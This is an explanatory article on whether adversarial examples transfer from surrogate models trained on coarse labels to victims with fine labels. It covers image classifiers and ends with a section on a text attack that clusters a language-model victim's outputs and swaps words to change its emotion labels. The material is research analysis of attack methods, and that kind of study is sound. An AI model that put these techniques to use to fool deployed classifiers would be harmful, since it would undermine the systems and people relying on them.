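# How the label granularity of a surrogate model affects the transfer of adversarial examples

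## Surrogates, victims and the labels they are trained on

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known case, Ian Goodfellow and co-workers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier that had labelled the original correctly labelled the altered version "gibbon" with high confidence. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a review of the early literature, reproduces the picture.

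Adversarial examples are easiest to craft with access to the model's internals, which an attacker often lacks. The attacker can instead train their own model, the surrogate, craft adversarial examples against it, and submit them to the model they want to fool, the victim. If an example crafted on the surrogate also fools the victim, it has transferred.

The attacker must decide which labels to train the surrogate on. Label granularity means how finely a set of labels divides the same inputs. A photograph can carry the coarse label "dog" or the fine label "beagle", and a sentence can carry the coarse label "positive" or the fine label "joy". Coarse labels are easier to obtain, because people can assign them quickly and an algorithm can assign them automatically by grouping similar inputs, which produces cluster labels. Attackers and defenders should therefore care how well attacks transfer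 from a surrogate trained on a few broad categories to a victim that separates many narrow ones.

### How a gradient attack finds an adversarial example

A classifier learns by lowering its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts the model and leaves the inputs alone. A gradient attack freezes the model and adjusts the input so that the loss goes up. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, write the aim as

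$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y)$$

Here $x$ is the clean input, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the classifier and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. The condition under "arg max" is the perturbation budget, which keeps the altered input $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. Image studies usually measure that distance by the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

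Attacks approach the maximum in small steps, each of the form

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left( x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_t), y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ measures how the loss changes with each pixel. The sign function keeps only whether the pixel should go up or down to raise the loss, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ moves any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. This attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with a chosen wrong label and steps in the direction that lowers the loss.

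In a transfer attack, both $f$ and $y$ belong to the surrogate, so the gradient depends on how fine-grained the surrogate's labels are. If its only labels are "dog" and "cat", the gradient for an image of a beagle leads away from "dog". The formula does not favor turning the beagle into a basset hound, even if the victim has separate labels for the two breeds.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

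Neither formula includes the victim, so transfer needs an explanation. An early explanation concerns decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where a model's answer changes. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured distances to these boundaries for models that read handwritten digits. With two neural networks, a digit had to move an average of 1.64 units in the adversarial direction to cross the surrogate's boundary, and the victim's boundary was only 0.32 units from that point. Their attack moved digits 5 units, far enough to cross both. They also built a variant of the digit data on which examples failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, so two models can both be vulnerable to adversarial examples without being vulnerable to the same ones.

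Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, put more weight on gradients. If the surrogate's loss and the victim's loss rise in similar directions, a step that hurts one will tend to hurt the other. They measure the similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$S = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_F \cdot \nabla_x \ell_G}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F\| \, \|\nabla_x \ell_G\|}$$

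with $F$ the surrogate and $G$ the victim. They prove a lower bound on transfer that rises with this similarity. Smoothness enters the bound too, meaning how little a model's gradient changes as the input moves. One of their experiments bears on labels. They altered the surrogate's training in four ways, one of which was label smoothing, which leaves the images alone and shifts a little of the probability in each training label to the wrong classes. All four lowered gradient similarity and all four made transfer worse. Changing the labels alone can evidently turn a surrogate's gradients away from the victim's, although label smoothing is a much gentler change than merging a hundred classes into twenty.

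In a more recent account, adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The directions that stand for different concepts then overlap, so a small change along one disturbs others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks exploit these overlaps and that models trained on similar data develop similar ones. In small synthetic networks, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements of features converged. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) links superposition to adversarial examples in toy models and in an image classifier. If the account is right, the number of classes itself matters. ResNet-18, a common image network, has only 512 dimensions for distinguishing the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet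 photograph collection, whereas a model with two classes does not need to crowd its class directions in that way.

Transfer seems to depend on the input that the models share. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared perturbations of the image with perturbations inserted at a layer inside the network. The image perturbations transferred between image classifiers, but those inserted inside the network transferred little or not at all.

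### The usual test, and what a real attacker has

Most studies of transfer use two models trained on the same public dataset with the same classes, and test whether adversarial examples made on one fool the other. The benchmark in the 2026 review by Wang, Ge and colleagues is typical. It uses ImageNet images and classes, a ResNet-50 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The plain iterative attack described above, run for ten steps, fools the surrogate on 99.6% of images. It fools VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, on 7.5%. Stronger attacks do much better, but adversarial examples often fail to transfer even when the models share training data and labels.

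An outside attacker rarely has a surrogate that shares so much of the victim's data and labels. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers by what each assumed the attacker had. The most explored setting was complete overlap, where the surrogate and victim use the same kinds of input and the same labels. They think a more realistic attacker has plenty of roughly similar data, from the internet or open image collections, but cannot sample from the victim's private training distribution. At the time they found no attack designed for that setting. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020) had already warned that assuming access to the victim's data makes transfer look easier than it is, and Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) repeat the criticism in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks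 With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) points out that an attacker who cannot query the victim may not even know which classes the two models share.

### Four things that change together

Giving a surrogate "fewer labels" can mean several different things, and experiments often change more than one of them at once. CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, makes the differences easy to see. Its training set has 50,000 images in 100 classes, 500 to a class. The classes fall into 20 superclasses of five each, a superclass being a coarse class made by merging several fine ones. Orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips, for instance, make up "flowers". Suppose the victim knows all 100 fine classes. An attacker could train any of these surrogates:

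| Surrogate's training set | Labels | Images | Images per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, fine labels | 100 | 50,000 | 500 |
| All images, superclass labels | 20 | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| Images of 20 fine classes only | 20 | 10,000 | 500 |
| A fifth of the images from every fine class | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

Only the superclass surrogate has a different granularity. It is trained on the same images as the 100-class surrogate, but with broader labels. The surrogate with 20 fine classes has as few labels as the superclass surrogate, but they are as narrow as those of the 100-class surrogate. It can still distinguish orchids from tulips if both are among its 20 classes, and it is not trained on the other 80 classes. Comparing it with the 100-class surrogate therefore shows some of the effect of the number of classes but very little of the effect of granularity.

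Class overlap, the share of classes that surrogate and victim have in common, can vary independently of the number of classes and their fineness. If each model is trained on a different half of the 100 classes, the overlap is zero, but the number of classes and their fineness match exactly. Overlap is also hard to count when one label set is coarser than the other. The superclass surrogate shares no class names with the victim, but its "flowers" class contains five of the victim's classes.

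The amount of training data is the hardest of the four to hold constant. Merging labels leaves the total at 50,000 images but gives each label five times as many, and returning to 500 images per label means discarding four fifths of the data. An experimenter can match the total or the number per label, but not both. A study that reports only one of these comparisons can't show whether its coarse surrogate did better or worse because of the labels or because of the number of examples. Models can also share labels without sharing data. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* built two models with the same ImageNet superclass labels but filled each superclass with different fine classes, so the two had no training images in common.

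Other differences can have much larger effects than all of these. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors with the same two labels, real and manipulated, so granularity was constant. They tested adversarial examples made on each detector against the others, and compared pairs of detectors that matched on every recorded property except one. Under one attack, sharing the same network design raised the success rate by 22 percentage points. Under another, sharing the pretraining data raised it by 21 points and sharing the deepfake training data by 19. If a study changes the network or the data along with the labels, it could therefore find a 20-point difference to which the labels contributed nothing.

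### Why the usual measures mislead across label sets

Studies report transfer in two main ways. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the victim's prediction changes as the attacker wanted. The accuracy drop is the victim's accuracy on clean inputs minus its accuracy on attacked ones, in percentage points. Both measures work fairly well when every victim has the same classes, but they are poorly suited to comparing victims with different label sets.

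Accuracy drops can mislead when comparing models with different numbers of classes, because guessing gives them different accuracies. On a balanced test, guessing is right half the time with two classes and one time in 25 with 25 classes. If a perturbation leaves both models able only to guess, a binary model that began at 95% falls to 50%, a drop of 45 points, while a 25-class model that began at 84% falls to 4%, a drop of 80 points. The second drop is nearly twice the first, although the perturbation had the same effect on both models. Jalwana and colleagues report validation accuracies of 76 to 99% for their two-class models and 78.5 to 83.9% for their 25-class ones, so these starting accuracies are realistic.

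A simple correction divides the drop by the distance to guessing, with $k$ the number of classes:

$$\frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{attacked accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy} - 1/k}$$

By this measure, a drop of 36 points takes the binary model 80% of the way to guessing, while a drop of 40 points takes the 25-class model only half way, so the binary model is the more damaged of the two. A well-aimed perturbation can also push a model's accuracy below guessing. When Mamede and colleagues attacked each two-class detector directly, they succeeded on more than 99% of images on average. On a balanced test, a binary victim that scores well under 50% is good evidence of a real attack, because a model that guesses, or gives the same answer to everything, would still score 50%.

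The success rate has the same flaw. A victim that guesses at random gives the attack a 50% success rate with two classes and 96% with 25. The rate can also include errors that the attack didn't cause. If every input is counted, a victim that classifies 80% of clean images correctly shows a 20% success rate on untouched images. Victims with more classes usually make more errors on clean images, so this also inflates the success rate against victims with fine labels. Mamede and colleagues count only images that the victim classified correctly before the attack. Zhang and colleagues count a success only when both models are right before the perturbation and wrong after it, though when the models' labels differ in granularity, "right" means "dog" for one and "beagle" for the other.

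Large perturbation budgets can also distort measurements of transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that a high untargeted success rate at 16/255 may show only that the perturbation has damaged the image, which would hurt any model. They prefer 4/255, with targeted attacks as a second check. However, if the surrogate has no "beagle" class, an attacker cannot use it to target that class directly.

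Fine labels also make trivial successes possible. ImageNet has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, two wolf-like dogs, and Wiyatno and colleagues note that an untargeted attack can succeed by making a model mistake one for the other, which is easy and fairly harmless. The same perturbation would count as a failure against a victim model whose only label for both breeds is "dog".

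### Two opposed expectations

There is a reasonable argument that coarse labels should help the attacker. A surrogate that must put beagles, poodles and huskies in one class has to learn features that dogs share. Any competent victim probably uses those features too, so perturbations that disrupt them should transfer. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from experiments on adversarial training that did not vary the labels. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that perturbations from surrogates trained on adversarial examples lowered other models' accuracy more than perturbations from ordinary surrogates did, which fits the idea that disrupting general visual features affects more models. But it used the large perturbation budget that Wang, Zheng and colleagues distrust, and Zhang and colleagues had found that adversarial training helps transfer only when it is mild.

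The opposite argument is that coarse labels can keep a surrogate from learning features the victim uses. If "dog" is the only label, the surrogate doesn't need to learn the differences in ears or coat that separate one breed from another. Its loss may then barely respond to those features, and its gradients will point elsewhere. It may not even learn what dogs have in common if a shortcut in the background is enough to classify them. Jalwana and colleagues suspect that models with few classes may settle on features with little meaning, a conjecture based on maps of the image regions their models relied on and on the models' validation accuracies. The two arguments differ on whether a network trained on coarse labels learns the general features of a category or just any features sufficient to predict the label.

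## What follows when broad categories contain narrow ones

Another argument for coarse surrogates applies regardless of which features they learn. Every beagle is a dog, so a perturbation that stops a model from classifying an image as "dog" must also stop it from classifying the image as "beagle". An attacker who can change the coarse label should therefore need no further perturbation to change the fine one.

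### The nesting argument and its missing step

Let $V(x)$ be the victim's fine label for an input $x$, let $S(x)$ be the surrogate's coarse label, and let $g$ map each fine label to its coarse one, so that $g(\text{beagle}) = \text{dog}$. Suppose that the two models agree on the coarse label of the clean input and of the perturbed input $x'$:

$$S(x) = g(V(x)), \qquad S(x') = g(V(x'))$$

If the perturbation changes the surrogate's output, then $g(V(x))$ and $g(V(x'))$ also differ. Since $g$ maps each fine label to only one coarse label, $V(x)$ and $V(x')$ must be different fine labels. The converse does not hold, because a victim can switch from "beagle" to "poodle" while $g$ maps both to "dog". Attacks should therefore transfer more reliably from coarse labels to fine ones than from fine to coarse. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) uses coarse-to-fine transfer as its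 working hypothesis for sentences.

The logic is sound, but the second equation assumes most of what an attacker would want to prove. If the surrogate classifies a perturbed beagle as "cat" and the victim still labels it "beagle", the models no longer agree, and the argument does not apply. Any two competent models will mostly agree about ordinary photographs of dogs, but this does not imply that they will agree on inputs an attacker has selected because one of them fails on those inputs.

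A simple bound shows how much depends on this. Let $a$ be the share of inputs on which the surrogate's answer changes, $d_0$ the share of clean inputs on which the models disagree about the coarse label, and $d_1$ the same share after the perturbation. Then

$$\text{share of inputs on which the victim's answer changes} \;\ge\; a - d_0 - d_1$$

because the argument holds on every input that remains after the subtraction. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, for instance, the plain attack fooled the surrogate on nearly every image but the vision transformer on only 7.5%. The two models can then agree on no more than about 8% of the attacked images, so $d_1$ is at least 92% and the bound guarantees almost nothing. Merging labels might make agreement more common, but that is an empirical matter.

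The argument also requires a map $g$ that assigns each narrow label to a single broad one. Superclasses provide this map by construction, but cluster labels may not, since photos of beagles on grass can fall in one cluster and photos of beagles on sofas in another.

### The gradient of a coarse label

Coarse labels also change the direction in which an attack moves. Take a model that outputs a probability $p_i$ for each fine class $i$, and read the coarse answer off it by adding up. The probability of "dog" is the sum over all breeds:

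$$p_c(x) = \sum_{i \in c} p_i(x)$$

Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, start from this sum to build attacks on the upper levels of a class tree. The gradient follows in two steps. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and $\nabla p_i = p_i \nabla \log p_i$. Dividing by $p_c$ gives

$$\nabla_x \log p_c = \sum_{i \in c} \frac{p_i}{p_c} \, \nabla_x \log p_i$$

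Each weight $p_i / p_c$ is one breed's share of the total dog probability, so the weights add up to one. The coarse gradient is therefore an average of the fine gradients that gives more weight to breeds with higher predicted probability.

Under the coarse loss, an attacker gains nothing by shifting probability between siblings, which are fine classes with the same parent. Suppose a small step moves probability $\delta$ from "beagle" to "poodle". The log-probability of beagle falls by about $\delta / p_{beagle}$, and that of poodle rises by about $\delta / p_{poodle}$. Multiplied by their weights, these changes become $-\delta / p_c$ and $+\delta / p_c$, which cancel. The coarse loss therefore does not change, even though the step may change the fine label.

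The contrast is sharper in the raw scores that a network computes for each class before converting them into probabilities. The table shows how fast the loss changes as each score rises when the true class is beagle. An attack tries to raise scores with a positive entry and lower those with a negative one.

| Class | Probability | Effect on the fine loss | Effect on the coarse loss |
|---|---|---|---|
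| Beagle | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.07 |
| Poodle | 0.30 | +0.30 | −0.03 |
| Tabby cat | 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Three quarters of the fine attack's upward push goes to "poodle", the nearest wrong answer. The coarse attack pushes "poodle" down along with "beagle", and all of its upward push goes to "tabby cat". The smaller numbers in the last column don't in themselves make the attack weaker, because the sign function discards the overall size of the gradient and only the relative sizes matter. Against a victim with fine labels, the coarse attack misses what is probably the easiest error to cause. Most of the fine attack's upward push is wasted on a victim with coarse labels, because mistaking a beagle for a poodle doesn't count as an error there.

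Jeanneret and colleagues found this trade-off when they attacked models directly. They trained image classifiers on photographs of 1,010 species, arranged in the biological tree of life, and perturbed images to change either the predicted species or a predicted parent group. To save computation, they replaced each sum with its largest term. Attacks on parent groups lowered species accuracy less than the ordinary attack did. When they succeeded, however, the predicted species was further from the true one, and the lowest group containing both was on average 0.86 to 1.67 levels higher in the tree.

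This analysis covers coarse answers computed from a model trained on fine labels. A surrogate trained only on "dog" and "cat" has no beagle score to average over, and it may have learned different features. The formula therefore captures only the effect of coarse labels during the attack, not during training.

### A worked example with four classes

The asymmetry is easy to calculate in a toy example where points are spread evenly over a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. The four quadrants are the fine classes, and the left and right halves are the coarse ones. The attacker moves a point just past the surrogate's nearest boundary, but can move it no further than 0.3.

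A coarse surrogate's only boundary is the vertical line through the center. The attack can push any point whose horizontal coordinate is between −0.3 and 0.3 across this line, and these points make up 30% of the square. Crossing the line changes both the point's half and its quadrant, so the attack succeeds on 30% of points against either victim.

A fine surrogate also has a horizontal boundary. The attack fails only on points more than 0.3 from both lines, which have probability $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$, so it succeeds against the fine victim on 51% of points. By symmetry, half of those points are nearer to the vertical line and so cross it. Only that crossing changes the coarse label, so the attack succeeds against the coarse victim on 25.5% of points.

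| Surrogate | Success against the fine victim | Success against the coarse victim |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse (two halves) | 30% | 30% |
| Fine (four quadrants) | 51% | 25.5% |

The same results can support opposite conclusions, depending on which inputs a study counts. Every attack that works on the coarse surrogate also works on the fine victim, while only half of those that work on the fine surrogate work on the coarse victim. If a study counts only examples that fooled the surrogate, coarse-to-fine transfer looks perfect. If it counts all inputs, an attacker facing a fine victim does much better with a fine surrogate. The gap widens with more classes. Five independent two-way features would produce 32 fine classes. Against a fine victim, a fine surrogate would then succeed on $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%, of inputs, while a coarse surrogate that uses one feature would stay at 30%. Against a victim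 that uses only that one feature, the fine surrogate would drop to 17%.

The example overstates transfer because the surrogate and victim have exactly the same boundaries. If the victim's vertical boundary were at 0.1 instead of 0, the models would still agree on the coarse label of 95% of clean points, and the attack would still change the coarse surrogate's label on 30%. But points that start on the left stop just past 0, short of the victim's boundary, so all of those attacks fail (15% of the square). Another 5% of points start between the two boundaries, where the victim labels them "left" both before and after the attack. The attack therefore transfers on only 10% of points, exactly the bound given above (30 − 5 − 15). The shift reduces clean agreement by five percentage points but removes two thirds of the transfer. Moving the same points the full 0.3 would raise transfer to 20%, which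 is one reason why transfer attacks often continue after the surrogate's label has changed.

In the square, the coarse boundary is also as easy to reach as the fine one, but on real images it was harder to reach. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025) describes an ImageNet classifier that first chooses among eight broad categories, then passes the image to a separate network for that category, with 393 fine classes in all. The classifier was attacked with DeepFool, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The average perturbation was 0.45% of the image's magnitude for changing the broad category and 0.20% for changing only the fine class. Some of the difference may come from the networks rather than the labels, since the coarse network was 96% accurate and the fine ones 78 to 90%.

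If the vertical line in the original square is made 2.25 times as hard to cross, to match that ratio, the coarse surrogate succeeds against the fine victim on only 13% of points, while the fine surrogate succeeds on 39%. Against the coarse victim, the fine surrogate succeeds on 11%. The coarse surrogate's disadvantage against a fine victim therefore grows from a factor of 1.7 to about three.

### Which wrong classes attacks reach

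Researchers noticed early that attacks on ImageNet models tend to produce uninteresting errors. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced an attack that targets the class the model gives the lowest probability, to produce more interesting errors, such as mistaking a dog for an airplane. The most complete count of the classes that models assign to transferred examples appeared in 2021.

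Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied seven networks trained on the usual 1,000 classes, from AlexNet to two vision transformers. They attacked the 19,025 validation images that all seven classified correctly, using two standard methods, and collected 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred from one network to another, the victim. In 71.1% of cases, the wrong class was among the victim's top five predictions for the clean image. They also used ImageNet's class tree to check how often the wrong class belonged to the same group as the right one. The last column below gives a baseline, the rate expected if the wrong class were drawn at random from the other 999.

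| Group of the original image | Classes in the group | Wrong class in the same group | Random wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% |
| Artifacts | 522 | 89.3% | 52.2% |
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Vehicles | 66 | 56.2% | 6.5% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Large groups score high partly because they contain more of the possible wrong answers, so the raw percentages exaggerate how strongly errors on dogs stay among canines. An attacked image of a feline is misclassified as another feline about 43 times as often as random errors would imply, compared with less than seven times for canines. There is hardly any effect for mechanisms, which are grouped by function and probably don't look much alike.

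These figures give an estimate of how many successful attacks are lost when fine labels are replaced with coarse ones. If the victim merged all canines into one label, about 85% of the successful attacks on dog photographs would no longer count. If its only labels were "organism" and "artifact", roughly 90% of the successes on images from those two groups would disappear, compared with 46% if the errors were random. Both losses are larger than the 50% in the toy square example.

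The percentages are only a rough guide, for several reasons. Ozbulak and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 38/255, more than twice the 16/255 common in transfer studies, to collect many examples. Each image contributes about 15 examples on average, so images that transfer easily count for more. Both attacks targeted a chosen class on the surrogate, and that choice could influence which class the victim predicts. Most importantly for the nesting argument, every surrogate had fine labels, so the study measures how much success a fine attack loses against coarser labels but can't show how well a coarse attack would do against fine ones.

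Image classifiers often confuse similar classes even without an attack. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) compares the mistakes that CIFAR-100 models make on clean images with those they make under a direct untargeted attack. For an ordinarily trained model, 33.7% of errors on clean images and 36.8% of errors under attack stayed within the correct superclass. Choosing at random among the 20 superclasses would give 5%. (Accuracy figures elsewhere in the paper imply about 25% under attack, still far above chance.) An untargeted attack appears mostly to cause confusions that the model was already prone to.

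But attacks can reach distant classes too. Ma and colleagues also ran a targeted attack that tried every fine class outside the correct superclass until one worked. With a budget of 4/255, it succeeded on all 1,000 test images against the ordinary model. In the square, the coarse surrogate did badly because most points were too far from the only boundary, but it would have succeeded everywhere if points could move a distance of 1 instead of 0.3. Against ordinary image models, the usual budgets seem to be large enough in the same way. If a coarse surrogate does badly there, it is more likely because its attacks cross its boundary in a direction that doesn't fool the victim than because they can't reach the boundary.

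Models trained on adversarial examples, usually called robust models, are different because the budget actually limits attacks on them. In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) trained two copies of ResNet-18 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, one on clean images and one on adversarial ones. They attacked each model directly, with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255, and recorded how often images from each class were misclassified as each of the other classes. Attacks on the robust model could fairly easily make it mistake one animal for another, but their success rate from the four vehicle classes to the six animal classes fell to almost zero. This pattern was much weaker in the ordinary model.

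To explain the difference, the researchers removed the non-linear parts of each network, leaving one vector of pixel weights per class. In the robust network, vectors from the same superclass pointed in nearly the same direction, and vectors from different superclasses pointed in nearly opposite directions. The researchers then added a training penalty that pulled the outputs within each superclass together. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding set of attacks, rose from 41.9% to 43.2% at the end of training, so the clustering may contribute slightly to robustness.

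Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, found the same pattern in robust models on six image datasets. On CIFAR-10, attacks almost never made a model classify a dog as a truck. Yet when Ma and colleagues attacked a robust CIFAR-100 model by trying every class outside the image's superclass, the attack failed on only 24.6% of images at 8/255. These results are compatible because CIFAR-10 has one broad division, between animals and vehicles, whereas CIFAR-100 has superclasses as similar as "large carnivores" and "medium-sized mammals". How hard it is to cross a coarse boundary depends on which classes it separates, not only on the number of coarse labels.

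The robust-model results also come from direct attacks, so they do not measure transfer. When Bai and colleagues instead made examples on an ordinary VGG-16, the robust model's accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 81.8%, compared with 50.1% under the direct attack. So few transferred examples succeeded that there is little to learn from the classes the model assigned them.

### Attacks carried between levels of one hierarchy

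The nesting argument works best when the victim makes its coarse decision first. Ma and colleagues built such a classifier for CIFAR-100. One network chooses among the 20 superclasses, 20 others each distinguish the fine classes within one superclass, and the system multiplies their probabilities. They then perturbed images using only the coarse network. When all the networks had ordinary training, this attack moved every image into a wrong superclass, while an attack on the whole system failed on 3.3% of images. After adversarial training, the coarse-only attack was less effective, failing on 30.0% of images compared with 24.4% for the attack on the whole system. But the coarse network is part of the victim, so the two can hardly disagree about a perturbed image's superclass. A real attacker can't be sure that the surrogate and the victim will agree.

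A more recent paper, *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests a weaker connection. It uses CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "This is a photo of a fox". Changing the texts changes the label set without any retraining, so the researchers could perturb images to defeat classification into superclasses, test them on the same model's fine classes, and then do the reverse. The labels change while the network, its training and the images stay fixed, which makes this an unusually clean test of granularity at the time of the attack.

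The most useful figures come from a version of CLIP that earlier researchers had made robust by training it on adversarial examples for fine classes. They are averages over 15 datasets at a very small perturbation budget, 1/255. Fine-class accuracy was 52.6% on clean images, 37.6% under a direct attack and 46.6% on images perturbed against the superclasses. The superclass attack therefore lowered fine-class accuracy by 6.0 points, 40% of the drop from the direct attack. Superclass accuracy was 61.8% on clean images, 47.2% under a direct attack and 55.3% on images perturbed against the fine classes. The fine-class attack therefore lowered superclass accuracy by 6.5 points, 45% of the drop from the direct attack.

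Because broad categories contain narrow ones, adversarial examples should transfer better from coarse labels to fine ones than the reverse, but these figures show no such advantage. The likely reason is that CLIP computes the score for "canine" from that label's text, not by adding up the scores of the breeds. An image can therefore stop matching "canine" best and still match "fox" better than any other fine label, even though both results come from the same network.

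Dong and colleagues conclude more favorably that perturbations made against superclasses are more generic and transfer effectively to fine classes. These perturbations do transfer, and a defense trained on perturbations that attack every level at once reached 44.3% robust accuracy, against 41.6% when the training attacked only fine classes. That gives defenders a reason to include superclasses, but it doesn't make a coarse attack the better choice against fine labels. The transfer results for the paper's own model are hard to interpret because its fine-class accuracy apparently rises from 62.1% to 63.3% under the superclass attack, which may be an error in the table. The averages also combine datasets with very different numbers of classes, so we can't correct the two directions of transfer for guessing, and the half-point gap between them is too small to establish that either is easier.

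## Text surrogates with two to four clusters against fine emotion labels

Dong and colleagues changed the labels on a single network, but a real attacker has to work with a separate surrogate. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, published by Wenqiang Wang and three co-workers in September 2025, covers that case for text. It presents a formal hypothesis that attacks on coarse labels transfer to fine ones, and an attack based on that hypothesis. The surrogates have two to four labels, while the victims are emotion classifiers with 28 labels and large language models that choose from five or six.

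An attack on a text classifier usually replaces words until the victim's predicted label changes. This is difficult if the victim gives one label to one sentence and three to the next, or if a language model responds with a label outside the list in its instructions. Wang's team call this behavior "dynamic outputs" and therefore use coarse labels. If "joy", "love" and "happy" all count as "positive", the set of coarse labels stays fixed and ordinary methods apply again.

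### The hypothesis and the example behind it

They call their claim the Coarse-Grained Label Transfer Attack hypothesis. For a text $x$ and its adversarial version $\tilde{x}$, it reads

$$f_s(x) \neq f_s(\tilde{x}), \qquad f_{LLM}(x) \neq f_{LLM}(\tilde{x}), \qquad \{f_{multi}(x) \cap f_{multi}(\tilde{x})\} \to \varnothing$$

Here $f_s$ is a surrogate trained on coarse labels, $f_{LLM}$ is a language model that gives one label, and $f_{multi}$ is a classifier that gives a set of labels. The first two conditions require the label to change. The third requires the sets before and after the attack to overlap less and less until they share no labels. The formula lists the three conditions side by side, but according to the surrounding text, the first causes the others, so an example that changes the coarse label should change the fine ones too.

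They illustrate this with a sentence that a multi-label classifier tags with "joy", "surprise" and "love". A language model labels it "happy", which was not among its six options. All of these labels seem positive, so a surrogate that distinguishes only positive, neutral and negative would presumably output "positive". The researchers expect that an attacker who rewords the sentence until the surrogate outputs "neutral" or "negative" will also change the fine labels.

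This repeats the nesting argument and omits the same step, that the surrogate and the victim must still agree about the text after the attack. Emotion labels add another problem. "Surprise" is not always positive, so a text can change from a pleasant surprise to a nasty one and keep its label. The multi-label victims use the labels from *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 58,009 Reddit comments for which raters chose among 27 emotions and "neutral". *GoEmotions* groups "surprise" as ambiguous.

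Wang's team recognize the difficulty. In another of their examples, a text labeled "disappointment", "annoyance", "remorse" and "surprise" is assigned to a negative cluster, and an edit that makes it non-negative may leave "surprise" in place. The same fine label can therefore appear under two coarse labels, but the nesting argument holds only if each fine label belongs to one.

Demszky and colleagues provide some support for the premise. When they clustered the 27 emotions by how raters had used them, the largest groups corresponded closely to kinds of sentiment. But they had ratings for the whole dataset, while Wang's attack has only 50 texts from which to find its categories.

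### Three clusters from fifty texts

The attacker in these experiments sees only the victim's final labels, not its probabilities or gradients. In the Textual Dynamic Outputs Attack (TDOA), the attacker sends 50 texts to the victim and records the labels it returns. T5, a public language model, converts each text and its labels into vectors, and TDOA joins the two. K-means then sorts the 50 joined vectors into three clusters, which provide the coarse labels. The researchers train a transformer to predict these labels from the text alone. Earlier that year, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous*, had clustered victim texts without the victim's labels.

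To attack a text, TDOA finds the cluster whose average text vector is least similar to the text's own. It then replaces influential words with synonyms that make the surrogate more likely to predict that cluster. In the paper's example, "hate" becomes "abhor" in a complaint about awful food. TDOA stops replacing words when the surrogate's label changes or when the cosine similarity between the vectors of the edited and original texts falls to 0.94. Identical texts have a similarity of 1.

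The stopping rule makes the hypothesis hard to check. The hypothesis concerns texts whose coarse label has changed, but TDOA also submits texts that reached the similarity limit before their label changed, and the success rates cover both. The paper does not report how often the surrogate's label changed, so readers cannot calculate how often a change of cluster led to a change of emotion label.

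It is also unclear whether the clusters correspond to emotions. The vectors encode the text as well as its labels, so k-means could group texts by topic as easily as by mood. The researchers tried four ways of producing the vectors, including one-hot coding, which gives each item its own dimension and records no similarity in meaning between "joy" and "love". Attack success stayed between 40 and 50%, and no method was consistently best. One-hot vectors can still bring together texts that received the same label, so the clusters are not arbitrary. But they offer no obvious way to group "joy", "love" and "happy" under "positive", so the attack apparently works without that grouping.

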